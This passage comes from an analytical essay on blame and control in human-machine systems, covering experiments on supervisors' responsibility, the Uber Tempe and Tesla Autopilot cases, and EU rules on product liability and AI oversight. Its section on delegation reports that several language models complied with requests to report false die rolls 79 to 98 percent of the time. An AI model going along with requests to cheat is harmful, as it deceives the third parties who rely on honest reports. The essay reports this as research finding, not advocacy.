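The delivery case works the same way. The managers deserve blame for running the vehicles at dusk with one operator for twelve, and the engineers for releasing software that missed bicycles. The operator was given the job of preventing collisions but couldn't do it. Porter and colleagues hold that a role should be clear, suited to its context, practically achievable and free of conflict with the person's other duties. Her role wasn't achievable, and the managers could have found that out before the first vehicle left the depot. People can therefore use the framework to prevent crumple zones as well as to recognise them afterwards.

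It could also be abused. If we divide an accident into enough decisions and omissions, each person might answer for a small one and nobody for the cyclist's injuries. Porter and colleagues partly guard against this by treating a ship's collision as an occurrence in itself and asking who is responsible for it. They find that the ship's owner and manufacturer both plausibly meet the conditions for being the collision's authors. They don't work out how much blame each should bear, but suggest that people might give more to those who had more control.

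The framework also doesn't ensure that whoever is most to blame will pay. In the ship case, tracing the software's failure to a particular company may be extremely complicated. Porter and colleagues think the dead sailors' families might be tempted to sue over the cameras instead, because that claim would be much easier to establish.

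## Whether blame matches the control people have: experiments

The delivery company's operator could have very little control over a vehicle and still feel that she was driving it. After a collision, the public could blame her as if she had been. Experimenters have measured how much control supervisors have, how much they feel they have, and how much other people blame them, but mostly in separate studies with different tasks, so comparing the three requires care.

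### What reviewers add to a machine

Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, tested their measure of the human share on 60 students at Tel Aviv University. Each student played a factory inspector who accepted or rejected items by the length of a rectangle on a screen. Rectangles for defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped with those for good items. A red or green square showed whether a machine had classified the item as defective. Students gained a point for each correct decision, lost one for rejecting a good item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

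For half of the students, the lengths overlapped so much that a person judging by length alone could get only about 69% of items right, compared with about 87% for the other half. Every student worked with two machines, one right 69% of the time and the other 87%.

Douer and Meyer used their entropy formula to calculate the human share from the students' decisions. They also asked the students to rate their own contribution from 1 to 7 (for example, whether they could have done as well without the machine). In another question, they asked whether a human using that machine "remains responsible for the classification process".

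| Student's ability | Machine's ability | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution | A human remains responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 69% | 77% | 4.3 | 5.9 |
| Low | High | 12% | 46% | 2.5 | 4.3 |
| High | Low | 87% | 85% | 4.9 | 5.9 |
| High | High | 47% | 60% | 3.9 | 5.0 |

The model's predictions were fairly good except when a student of low ability worked with the better machine. A perfectly rational student would nearly always have followed that machine and had a share of 12%. The real students overestimated themselves and overruled it often enough to have a share of 46%. If they had always copied the machine, they would have been right 87% of the time, but their scores correspond to about 84% (assuming they made the two kinds of error equally often).

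So a larger human share can mean that a person is hindering the machine. These students arguably should answer for the extra errors, since they caused them, but people who ask for more human control over machines don't want this kind.

The high-ability students did improve on the better machine. Their scores correspond to about 90% right, compared with 87% for the machine alone and about 93% for the best possible combination of student and machine. They corrected more errors than they introduced, but they had good information of their own and up to 30 seconds per item.

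In a second experiment, 30 new students of low ability used two machines that were equally good at telling good items from defective ones. One weighed errors as the students did. The other was set so cautiously that it flagged nearly every defective item but also 65% of the good ones. The model predicts that a rational person's share would rise from 12% with the first machine to 73% with the second, and the measured shares were 43% and 85%. The students were therefore right to keep more of the decision when the machine weighed errors differently, though they again trusted the first machine too little.

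### What reviewers feel

The students' average sense of their own contribution correlated strongly (0.94) with their average measured contribution across the six combinations of student and machine in the two experiments. But a high correlation means only that the two rise and fall together. The predicted and measured shares correlated even more strongly (0.98), although one prediction was 12% when the measured share was 46%.

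The students also seem to have judged their contribution more by how good the machine looked than by what they had added. That worked well enough here because they could tell which machine was better. A reviewer supervising a machine that looks impressive but is unreliable might underestimate how much she matters, and so check less carefully.

Students of low ability rated their contribution with the better machine at only 2.5 out of 7, but their average answer on whether a human remains responsible was 4.3, slightly above the midpoint. Douer and Meyer put both sets of answers on a common scale and emphasise that the two sets follow the same pattern. The original scores also suggest that people can think they added little and still think that a human should answer for the result, but the questions were too different for the comparison to be strong evidence.

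The sense of control can also be wrong. *Task-irrelevant object response to action enhances the sense of agency* reports that people felt more in control of an object that a machine was moving if the object responded to their actions, even when the response had nothing to do with the task. The paper describes this increase as illusory. The delivery company could probably produce the same effect by making each vehicle flash its lights whenever the operator touched the screen. She might feel more in control of all twelve vehicles, but they would take just as long to stop.

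These experiments leave out much of what makes reviewing hard. The students learned after every item whether they had been right, whereas a loan reviewer may not find out for years. They also believed their job was to compare two machines, so they may have watched the machines more critically than an employee would. Their mistakes hurt nobody, and most of the students were studying engineering. Douer and Meyer leave the effect of limited time to later research.

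### Too little time to catch an error

The main problem for the operator with 1.5 seconds is limited time. Much of the evidence on this problem comes from drivers who supervise partly automated cars. Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, summarise research showing that such drivers lose track of the road and of what the car is doing. Their minds wander because the task is monotonous. If the automation suddenly fails, they may have no time left to act once they have worked out what is happening. Even highly trained pilots have trouble supervising an autopilot for long periods.

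This makes the delivery company's three-second figure look optimistic. An operator who has just started her shift and is watching one vehicle might well react in three seconds. After several uneventful hours watching twelve vehicles, she may need longer, and she may not notice that she has slowed down.

Another problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice too readily. *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, a paper on software that helps select job applicants, gives diffusion of responsibility as one possible cause. People feel less responsible for a task when they share it with colleagues, and the same can happen when they share it with a machine. If this contributes to automation bias, calling someone the machine's partner might make her worse at checking its advice.

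The Tel Aviv students, by contrast, trusted the better machine too little. The two findings are compatible, because the students had only one simple task and got constant feedback. Together, the findings show that people don't always trust machines too much. A company that wants to know whether its reviewers catch errors has to test them at their normal workload, preferably with some planted errors they don't expect.

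### Measuring control over a firefighting robot

Rotterdam's fire department uses robots to explore burning buildings and put out fires where it is too dangerous to send people. Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman (2024), in *Meaningful human control and variable autonomy in human-robot teams for firefighting*, asked how to measure meaningful human control over a more autonomous version of these robots. They held a focus group with five experts and looked for common themes in what they said.

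In the arrangement they discussed, the robot makes routine decisions and passes morally sensitive ones to its operator. She might have to decide, for example, whether to keep firefighters out of a building when this means that they can't rescue the people inside. The robot has to recognise that a decision is sensitive, and sometimes it won't. The operator should then notice and take the decision back. Verhagen and colleagues suggest classifying her responses in the way that researchers classify responses to alarms:

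| | She takes the decision back | She leaves it with the robot |
|---|---|---|
| The decision was morally sensitive | Hit | Miss |
| The decision was routine | False alarm | Correct rejection |

If the robot wrongly keeps 20 sensitive decisions during a set of simulations and the operator takes back 15, she has caught 75%, which is a useful measure of her control over the decisions that matter. Verhagen and colleagues suggest that false alarms are less of a problem, because a human still makes every sensitive decision. But an operator could catch all 20 by taking back every decision she saw, and she would then be doing the robot's work as well as her own. If that overloaded her, she would soon start to miss sensitive decisions too.

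The experts thought a team can have more or less meaningful control. They thought results could help to check for it, but its level depends on the reasons behind the results. A robot might get everybody out because the fire happened to spread away from the stairs, even though its operator never noticed that it had made a decision for her. Another operator might understand the situation perfectly and still lose someone. Verhagen and colleagues therefore propose measuring operators' awareness and performance in simulations, then interviewing them to find out what led to the results.

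The advice is sensible, but five people's opinions about how to measure control don't show that the method works, and the focus group didn't measure how much control any firefighter had. The advice is also relevant to studies of blame, because the public usually hears about a supervisor only after something has gone wrong.

### How people arrive at blame

The psychologists Bertram Malle, Steve Guglielmo and Andrew Monroe have a well-known model of how people decide whom to blame. In this model, people first notice that something bad has happened and think somebody caused it. They then ask whether that person did it intentionally, and the answer determines what they ask next.

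If people think an act was intentional, they ask about the person's reasons. A man who breaks a car window to rescue a dog gets much less blame than one who breaks it to steal a bag. If they think the act was unintentional, they ask whether the person had a duty to prevent it and was able to. A passer-by may have had no chance of reaching a runaway pram, but a childminder who was holding the handle could have stopped it.

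On this model, an intention makes some questions about control much less important, so people don't simply add up intention and control. For example, they would ask why the gunman in the dark room fired, not how good his aim was. The delivery operator falls on the model's other branch, because nobody thinks she meant to hurt the cyclist. People would therefore ask whether she had a duty to stop the vehicle and whether she could have stopped it. She had the duty, but she couldn't have stopped it. If people reason as the model describes and know about the 1.5 seconds, we would expect them to hardly blame her.

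The model describes how people judge one person at a time. It doesn't predict whether people who have excused the operator will go on to judge the managers and engineers, or how they will judge them.

### When a person and a machine both make a mistake

Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018), in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, asked Americans recruited online about cars with two drivers. The main driver steered, and the second driver watched and could take over. Each could be a human or a machine. In one kind of story, the main driver was on a safe course, but the second driver wrongly swerved and killed a pedestrian. In the other, the main driver was heading for a pedestrian and neither driver swerved.

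Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each driver was to blame and how far each had caused the death. The two ratings were so similar that Awad and colleagues combined them. Their first study, with 786 participants, gave these averages:

| Main driver | Second driver | Who made a mistake | Main driver's rating | Second driver's rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Machine | Second driver | 19 | 84 |
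| Machine | Human | Second driver | 16 | 87 |
| Human | Machine | Both | 78 | 53 |
| Machine | Human | Both | 57 | 73 |
| Human | Human | Both | 74 | 74 |
| Machine | Machine | Both | 68 | 69 |

If only one driver made a mistake, people gave that driver most of the blame, whether human or machine. But when a human and a machine both made mistakes, people blamed the machine less than the human. They also blamed it less than they blamed a machine that did exactly the same thing with another machine as its partner.

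The human's rating, by contrast, was about the same as when the other driver was also human. Unlike the operator in a moral crumple zone, the human wasn't blamed more because the machine was blamed less. Total blame was therefore lower, which could still benefit a manufacturer.

People rated humans and machines as about equally competent, so a belief that the machine was less capable does not seem to explain why they blamed it less. Awad and colleagues leave the explanation open. Perhaps people weren't sure what it means to blame a machine, and having a human to blame made it easier to avoid the question.

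In a second study, with 779 participants, a fully autonomous car failed to avoid a pedestrian. Participants gave its human occupant an average rating of 33, although she had no way to control the car, and gave the car or its manufacturer 76. The occupant's rating might mean that people think she accepted some of the risk by getting in, or only that participants avoid the bottom of a scale. The second explanation has some support, because ordinary cars and their manufacturers got 36 when a human driver failed to swerve.

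The difference between humans and machines disappeared in a third study, with 973 participants, in which the drivers had to choose between killing one pedestrian and killing five. The difference may therefore be limited to clear mistakes. Other studies have found different patterns. *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming* describes one in which people judged a crash caused by automation more harshly than an equally serious crash caused by a human, and thought its victims deserved more compensation.

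In *The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, when an AI system or robot was supervised rather than fully autonomous, participants held its supervisor more responsible and the other people and organisations connected with it less responsible. A delivery company that adds a human supervisor might therefore be blamed less for collisions, even if the supervisor can't prevent any of them.

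Neither result shows that people ignore control. In Awad and colleagues' stories, each driver had a chance to act and made a mistake, so the study tested whether people treat the same mistake differently. To test whether people excuse someone who couldn't have acted in time, experimenters have to vary how able the person was to do so.

### Drivers who had little chance

Beckers and colleagues tried to do this with 250 licensed drivers, 12 of whom they excluded for failing attention checks. Participants read about Robyn, whose partly automated car had driven well for a long time. Then a situation arose that the car couldn't handle, and it signalled her to take over at once. She failed to, and the car crashed. In one version, she had been watching the road. In the others, she had been distracted for a short or long time, either because she chose to use the car's entertainment system or because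 her mind had wandered.

Participants rated how aware Robyn was, how able she was to take over, and how responsible she, the car and its manufacturer were, all from 0 to 100. They understood that distraction had made her less aware and less able to avoid the crash, but they blamed her more when she was distracted than when she was attentive. Whether she had been choosing a podcast or daydreaming about dinner made no significant difference. In Beckers and colleagues' statistical model, the car's responsibility was about 65 points below hers and the manufacturer's about 56 points below.

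Ability may still have had some effect, even though the result wasn't significant. Each extra point of ability went with an estimated 0.07 extra points of responsibility, with a margin of error from −0.07 to 0.23. At the top of that range, a driver who was 50 points less able would be about 12 points less responsible, which is a noticeable reduction but far from proportional. So participants probably didn't follow the ambitious version of the degree view, and there is little sign that they followed the principle that responsibility shouldn't exceed ability.

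They may have had a good reason not to. Distraction made Robyn less able to prevent the crash, but many people would also consider it a fault, like the drunk driver's choice to drink. Many of the participants' comments fit this explanation. Participants wrote that she should have supervised the car, that she should have expected it to fail sometimes, or that she had chosen to use it. Defenders of tracing use similar arguments about duties and earlier choices.

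That explanation works better for the podcast than for the daydream. People can't just decide not to let their minds wander, and watching a car drive itself for an hour makes it more likely. Participants who traced the crash to Robyn's choice to use the car would also have to think she knew, or should have known, how an hour of watching would affect her attention. Beckers and colleagues suspect many drivers don't know this. They didn't tell participants about the research on supervision, and 201 of the 250 had rarely or never driven a partly automated car.

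Beckers and colleagues asked how "responsible" each party was, a word they chose to cover legal, causal, moral and role responsibility. A participant who gave Robyn 80 might therefore have meant that she deserved blame, that supervising was her job, or that she should explain what happened. The paper's title says that people blame drivers for crashes they can't reasonably avoid, which is a plausible reading of the scores but not the only one.

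People do seem to take account of control when a scenario clearly removes it. Beckers and colleagues cite studies in which people blamed a car's manufacturer more if the car had no steering wheel, pedals or other means of overriding it. *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution* found a similar pattern after randomly assigning 300 people to read that an AI system had a small, medium or large part in a legal decision. As the AI system's part grew, the human's average responsibility rating fell from 5.6 to 4.4 to 3.9 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the AI system's rose from 2.0 to 3.2 to 4.8.

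The scenarios in that study stated how much authority the human had, so participants had more or less been given the answer. Still, together with the results about Robyn, the study suggests that people notice whether someone has the authority or equipment to intervene, but give much less weight to whether an ordinary person could use it in time. If so, the public may blame the delivery operator because she has a brake, and may never hear about the 1.5 seconds.

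### Asking a machine for profit

In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people behave worse when they can set a machine a goal and leave the method to it. For example, a dispatcher who wants parcels delivered by any means can give a vehicle a deadline without mentioning the cycle lane. The participants, all in the United States, saw ten rolls of a die and earned 1 to 6 cents for each, depending on the number reported, so a false report could earn them more.

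In the first study, with 597 participants, some people reported the rolls themselves and the others had a machine do it. Participants in the second study, with 801, could choose whether to use the machine. The participants who used it gave their instructions in one of three ways. They wrote an explicit rule for each roll ("if it's a 2, report a 5"), chose one of three sets of examples for the machine to learn from, or set a dial somewhere between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". The results of the two studies were very similar:

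| How the rolls were reported | Participants who were fully honest |
|---|---|
| By the participant | About 95% |
| By a machine following explicit rules | About 75% |
| By a machine trained on chosen examples | About 50% |
| By a machine with a goal set on a dial | About 15% |

Part of the difference between 95% and 15% may come from how Köbis and colleagues defined honesty. The dial had seven settings, and only "maximize accuracy" counted as fully honest. Someone who picked a setting at random would count as honest one time in seven, or about 14%. With the examples, it would be one time in three. Köbis and colleagues found that their main results held when they used the numbers reported instead of these categories. That reduces the concern about how people who moved the dial slightly were classified, but does less to address people who didn't think about what the dial did.

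They explain the results by saying that a vague instruction lets people profit from a lie without having to tell one or spell one out. This seems likely, but their questions about what participants felt gave no clear answer. Participants also didn't seek out the vaguer methods as much as the explanation might suggest. In the second study, about half used the machine whichever method it offered. (Each of them saw only one method, so this doesn't show which they would have preferred.)

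There is good reason to reject the claim that only explicit intent counts for accountability, even though the experiment didn't test who deserves blame. If the claim were true, the people who wrote "if it's a 2, report a 5" would be accountable for a false report, while those who turned the dial to profit might not be, although more people cheated with the dial. A company could also protect itself by replacing its rules with goals.

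A more careful view that ties accountability to intention can account for the dial. The rolls were fixed, so the machine could increase the profit only by misreporting them. People who understood this and chose "maximize profit" accepted the lies as a way to get the money, and arguably intended them. Anyone who didn't understand it didn't intend the lies, but might have been careless if the screen explained it clearly. The finding therefore counts against requiring an explicit instruction for accountability, but leaves open whether accountability should follow intention in some broader sense.

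Intentions are also hard to read from ordinary language. In a third study, 390 people wrote instructions for a human or a machine in their own words. The writers classified about 25% of their instructions as asking for some cheating. Independent readers classified 40% that way, mostly because they saw more requests for partial cheating. Either the writers were reluctant to admit what they meant, or the readers saw intentions that weren't there.

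When people in that study asked outright for full cheating, about half of the human agents reported honestly, although they lost money by doing so. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time, and Llama 3.3 complied 79% of the time. Newer models have replaced these, so the percentages may no longer hold. But if a machine does whatever it is asked, the person who asks has more power over the result than someone who has to persuade another human.

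*Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that delegating to machines made people more cooperative in a game about a shared danger, so delegating to machines doesn't always make people behave worse. It also describes an older experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, in which people who had to share money through a human agent tended to choose agents who gave away the least. This suggests that people also leave unpleasant decisions to other humans.

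### Whether the blame is fair

The driver may not deserve blame even if most people blame her. They may not know how little time she had, or they may give it too little weight. Beckers and colleagues argue that the blame in their study may be unreasonable, but the ratings alone can't show this. Their argument also depends on the principle that responsibility should match ability, which participants can reject if they think drivers are accountable for having chosen the car.

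Experiments can still test the facts that each side relies on. If most buyers didn't know how badly people supervise cars, it would be harder to trace a crash to a buyer's informed choice and easier to trace it to a manufacturer that did know. If most buyers had read a clear warning and could realistically follow it, the case for blaming them would be stronger.

Experiments can also show people their own inconsistencies. Someone who rates a machine 68 for a mistake when its partner is another machine, but 57 for the same mistake when its partner is a human, should be able to explain why the partner matters. If they can't, they have a reason to change one of the ratings, though the experiment doesn't show which one.

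A better test of whether people excuse a lack of control would keep the driver's conduct the same. All participants could read that the delivery operator watched her screens all evening and reacted as fast as anyone could. Some would also read that her alert came 1.5 seconds before the collision, and others that it came ten seconds before but her brake failed. The experimenters would also have to ask separately whether she deserves blame and whether she owes the cyclist an explanation, because someone could reasonably answer no to the first and yes to the second.

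## How law divides accountability by control, knowledge and intent

The delivery company's managers could face a criminal trial, a lawsuit and a regulator's inquiry over the same collision, and losing one wouldn't mean losing the others. A prosecutor would have to prove what each manager knew or intended. The cyclist's lawyer would mostly argue about who should pay, and how much. A regulator might ask only whether the company had given its operator a job a person could do.

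### The commander who meant no harm

Suppose a commander releases an autonomous weapon near a village, intending it to hit only tanks, and it destroys a bus full of civilians. Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, a person is normally guilty only if they acted with intent and knowledge. Someone intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events", which the Court's judges have read as virtual certainty. Of the four ways the dispatcher could relate to a cyclist's injury, only aiming at it or knowing it was certain would normally be enough.

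A prosecutor could bring two charges. The first is intentionally directing an attack against civilians, which fails because she directed hers at tanks. The second is launching an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive compared with the expected military advantage. This charge also fails unless she knew her attack would cause such harm.

Suppose she had read in a test report that the weapon mistakes a bus for a tank in one attack out of 50. A 2% risk is far from virtual certainty, so she lacks the required knowledge. But if her army launches 500 such attacks, it should expect to hit about ten buses, and the chance that it hits none is less than one in 10,000. The general who approved all 500 was practically certain that civilians would die, but no officer who launched a single attack was. This may not help the prosecutor, because the second charge concerns what someone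 knew about an attack, and the general may not have launched any of them. Matthias's argument for responsibility gaps had the same ambiguity between a particular event and a kind of event, which made it hard to say whether anyone could foresee the harm.

Recklessness, which means knowingly taking an unjustified risk, would change the result. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted this standard in 2003, when it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general, over the sniping and shelling of civilians in Sarajevo. It held that a person who recklessly attacks civilians does so "wilfully", and that negligence isn't enough. By that standard, the commander's guilt would depend on whether a 2% risk to a bus was justified, given what the tanks were about to do and whether she had a safer weapon.

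A recklessness rule has to be limited to unjustified risks. The laws of war allow attacks that will foreseeably harm some civilians, if the harm isn't excessive, so a rule that made every known risk criminal would turn most lawful attacks on towns into crimes. Even a well-drafted recklessness rule doesn't cover the commander who never opened the test report, since she didn't know about the risk she was taking.

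Under the doctrine of command responsibility in Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a military commander is guilty of crimes committed by forces under her effective control if she knew or should have known about them and failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" is a much lower standard than virtual certainty, and it lets a court convict a commander who neglected to find out what her soldiers were doing.

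However, a commander can be guilty only if somebody else has committed a crime. If a soldier sent the weapon after the bus because he wanted to kill the passengers, his commander may be guilty too. If the weapon hit the bus by mistake, the soldier is innocent, and the weapon can't be guilty because it has no intentions of the kind Article 30 requires, so there was no crime for the commander to prevent. One could amend the law to count the weapon as a subordinate, but it would be simpler to create a new offence of releasing a weapon without taking reasonable steps to learn what it does.

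Command responsibility also requires a fairly high degree of control. In 2016 the Court convicted Jean-Pierre Bemba, a Congolese politician and militia leader, over murders, rapes and looting by his troops in the Central African Republic. Two years later a narrow majority of the appeal judges acquitted him, partly because the trial judges had paid too little attention to the difficulties of commanding troops remotely in a foreign country. A commander can therefore be convicted only if she had enough control and the required knowledge, and someone committed a crime.

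This does not prevent the victims from claiming compensation, because a state can be responsible for its armed forces' breach of the laws of war even when no individual is guilty. That may not satisfy someone who, like Sparrow, thinks respect for the dead requires that a person be responsible.

### The safety driver in Tempe

Ordinary criminal law can punish people for harm they neither wanted nor expected. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver behind the wheel, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed, but she was looking down.

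Investigators from the National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her alternately as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and it lost the history of her movement each time the classification changed. Its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing the road away from a pedestrian crossing. The software detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed its response by one second, because Uber had programmed a delay to prevent needless braking. The alarm sounded about 0.2 seconds before the car hit her. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car, and some months earlier it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one.

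An alert 0.2 seconds before a crash is even less useful than the delivery operator's 1.5 seconds. But the investigators concluded that, even without the alert, an attentive driver would probably have seen Herzberg in time to avoid her or at least slow down. They gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety procedures and weak supervision of its drivers as contributing factors.

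In 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber with a crime. A grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide the next year, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. She received three years of supervised probation.

The two offences differ in an odd way. Under Arizona law, criminal negligence means failing to notice a serious and unjustified risk, whereas endangerment requires recklessness, which means noticing the risk and disregarding it. On paper, Vasquez admitted to a worse state of mind than the one in the original charge, but not to causing a death. (Plea bargains often produce such results, and this one shouldn't be read as a finding about what she was thinking.)

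Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits part of this case. Vasquez had enough control to be at fault, unlike the delivery operator. But Uber made the decisions that left one bored person as the only protection against faulty software, and those decisions were spread among its engineers and managers. A criminal court needs a particular defendant with a guilty state of mind, or a way to attribute that state of mind to a company. It is much easier to prove that a driver was looking at a phone than to prove who should have realised that one driver was too few.

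### Tesla's 33 percent

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. Autopilot steers and keeps its distance from other cars, but the driver has to supervise it. McGee dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside the Chevrolet. The crash killed her and severely injured him.

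Both McGee and Vasquez were looking away from the road while software drove, but the civil jury in Miami could divide the fault between driver and company, which the Arizona prosecutors could not. Under comparative fault, a jury gives each party a percentage of the fault, and each pays that percentage of the loss. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that the jurors put 33% on Tesla in August 2025. The other 67% fell to McGee, who had already settled with the victims.

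Tesla's 33% share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo. That is $42.6 million together, which implies a total loss of about $129 million. The percentages must add up to 100, so they can be used to divide the loss, unlike Chockler and Halpern's degrees of responsibility, which can add up to 6.

The 33% is Tesla's share of the fault under Florida law, not a measure of its control over the car. Control affects a party's share, since nobody is at fault for what they couldn't affect, but knowledge and honesty matter too. Tesla had no control at the moment of the crash. McGee had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the car's automatic speed control, and he could have braked at any time. The jurors faulted Tesla mostly for what it had done years earlier, in designing Autopilot and in describing it to buyers. Juries don't have to publish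 their reasoning, so we can't tell how much of the 33% was for the design and how much for the advertising.

The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which do not depend on shares of fault and make up about 82% of what Tesla has to pay. Florida allows punitive damages only for intentional misconduct or gross negligence, which the state's law defines as something close to conscious disregard for other people's safety. So a civil case can also depend on the defendant's state of mind when the aim is to punish. If the jurors had found the same defects but thought Tesla had made an honest mistake, it would have owed less than a fifth as much.

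The judge refused to overturn the verdict, and Tesla has appealed. In September 2026, the victims' side told the appeal court that the jury had heard enough evidence to conclude that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*, 2026). In November, Tesla was still arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the collision (Curley, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*, 2026).

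These arguments are largely compatible. A driver who believes that the car will brake for him has a reason, though a poor one, to take his eyes off the road. If Tesla encouraged that belief, his recklessness results partly from Tesla's conduct, and a jury can blame both him and Tesla. Tesla's reply that carmakers don't insure the world against reckless drivers is fair when the maker did nothing to encourage the recklessness.

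Under comparative fault, if each party pays only its own share of the damages and one of them has no money, the victim loses that share. For example, a cyclist who is awarded 60% of her damages from a bankrupt delivery company and 40% from a developer collects only the developer's 40%.

### Manufacturers who keep control

European product liability law avoids that result, because a manufacturer's liability to an injured person doesn't shrink when somebody else also contributed to the harm. The manufacturer pays in full and can then try to recover some of the money from the others. Only the injured person's own fault can reduce the amount. The cyclist also doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, only that the product was defective and injured her. In that respect the law resembles strict answerability, although its remedy is money.

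The European Union has revised these rules for software. Its new Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Products sold earlier stay under the 1985 rules, so for years two identical delivery vehicles could fall under different rules.

Under the 1985 rules, a manufacturer could defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when it put the product into circulation. That defence made sense for a kettle, because its maker, like the person who throws a stone in Dennett's example, can do nothing more about it after selling it. It makes less sense for a vehicle whose developer can send it new software every month.

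The revised directive therefore uses the idea of the "manufacturer's control". A product is within that control if the manufacturer supplies or authorises a component, an update or a modification, or is able to supply updates. While that control lasts, the manufacturer can't use the old defence for defects caused by its software, by an update, or by the lack of an update needed to keep the product safe.

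Suppose a delivery vehicle goes on sale in January 2027 and detects bicycles well. An update in March makes it miss them at dusk, and it hits a cyclist in April. The developer can't avoid liability by showing that the vehicle was safe in January. The same is true if there was no March update, but cyclists had started to use a new kind of lamp that confused the software and the developer didn't send a fix. The directive makes the manufacturer pay for the harm if a missing update made the product unsafe, although it doesn't require anyone to send updates. If the owner failed to install a safety update that the manufacturer had supplied, that failure is beyond the manufacturer's control.

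Of these laws, this one comes closest to the degree view. The ability to change the product counts whether or not anyone used it, and nobody has to establish what anyone knew or intended. But the relevant control is over versions of the software, not over the braking on a particular evening.

The law also addresses part of Matthias's worry about machines that learn. Judges deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale, so a manufacturer can't easily escape liability by arguing that a vehicle learned to ignore bicycles on its own. States may still excuse manufacturers for defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time, but the defect must now have been undiscoverable for the whole period in which the manufacturer controlled the product.

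A manufacturer might respond by giving up control and selling vehicles that can't receive updates, much as a company under a crude degree view might buy vehicles that nobody can stop. This would be risky, because judges would still ask whether the vehicle was as safe as people are entitled to expect when it went on sale, and a driverless vehicle that nobody can repair remotely might well fail that test. The delivery company isn't a manufacturer unless it substantially modifies the vehicles. National negligence law governs its decision to give each operator twelve of them.

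### What Article 14 requires of oversight

The EU's AI Act will eventually cover the quality of the loan reviewer's control over the machine whose recommendations she approves. It classifies software that assesses people's creditworthiness or screens job applicants as "high-risk". Article 14 requires the builders of such systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use.

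The person who oversees the system must be able to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to notice when something is wrong
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar

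The first three items are about quality, and the last two are about degree. A reviewer who has a stop button but doesn't know when to press it doesn't meet the standard. Under Article 26, the bank that uses the software must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. For some systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features, at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

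The Act mostly leaves vehicles to their own safety rules and doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, so neither the delivery operator nor the commander would benefit from Article 14. The loan reviewer has to wait for it. The duties for uses such as credit and recruitment were due to apply from August 2026, but *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) notes that lawmakers have delayed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already have safety rules, such as lifts.

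Companies also lack detailed guidance. The technical standard meant to turn Article 14's human oversight rules into something an engineer can test was still a working draft early this year, according to Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) in *AI Agents Under EU Law*. They conclude that a high-risk agent can't currently satisfy the Act if its behaviour drifts in ways nobody can trace. Gardhouse and colleagues think the oversight rules suit agents poorly, because people deploy agents so that they don't have to watch them. The rules were written for software that gives an answer and then stops. An agent that takes hundreds of small steps an hour gives its overseer hundreds of outputs to disregard, override or reverse. Baum and colleagues proposed an agenda set in advance to address this problem.

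Melanie Fink, a legal scholar who has written on Article 14, worries that the overseer may become a "liability sponge" who takes the blame for a system's failures. The Act places duties on the companies that build and use the system and none on the overseer, but a company can use its records of meeting those duties to shift blame to her. After a bad decision, a bank can show that it trained its reviewer, warned her about automation bias and gave her the power to refuse any recommendation, and then ask why she didn't refuse this one. Each safeguard makes her excuse look weaker, even if it didn't make her better at the job.

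Whether that happens depends largely on how regulators read "effectively". If they accept a training certificate and a stop button as enough, Fink is probably right. If they make a bank test whether reviewers with 300 files a day catch planted errors, the same records will show when the job was impossible, and the bank will find it harder to blame the reviewer. "Support" in Article 26 could reasonably include enough time, but the Act sets no limit on how many files or vehicles one person can oversee.

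### A driver who isn't driving

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 stops treating the person in the driving seat as a supervisor, rather than trying to make her a better one. In a vehicle officially authorised to drive itself, the person who could take the wheel is a "user-in-charge". She is not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives while it is driving itself, so she cannot be convicted of careless driving if it runs a red light or hits a cyclist. She must still have insurance and make sure that children wear their seat belts.

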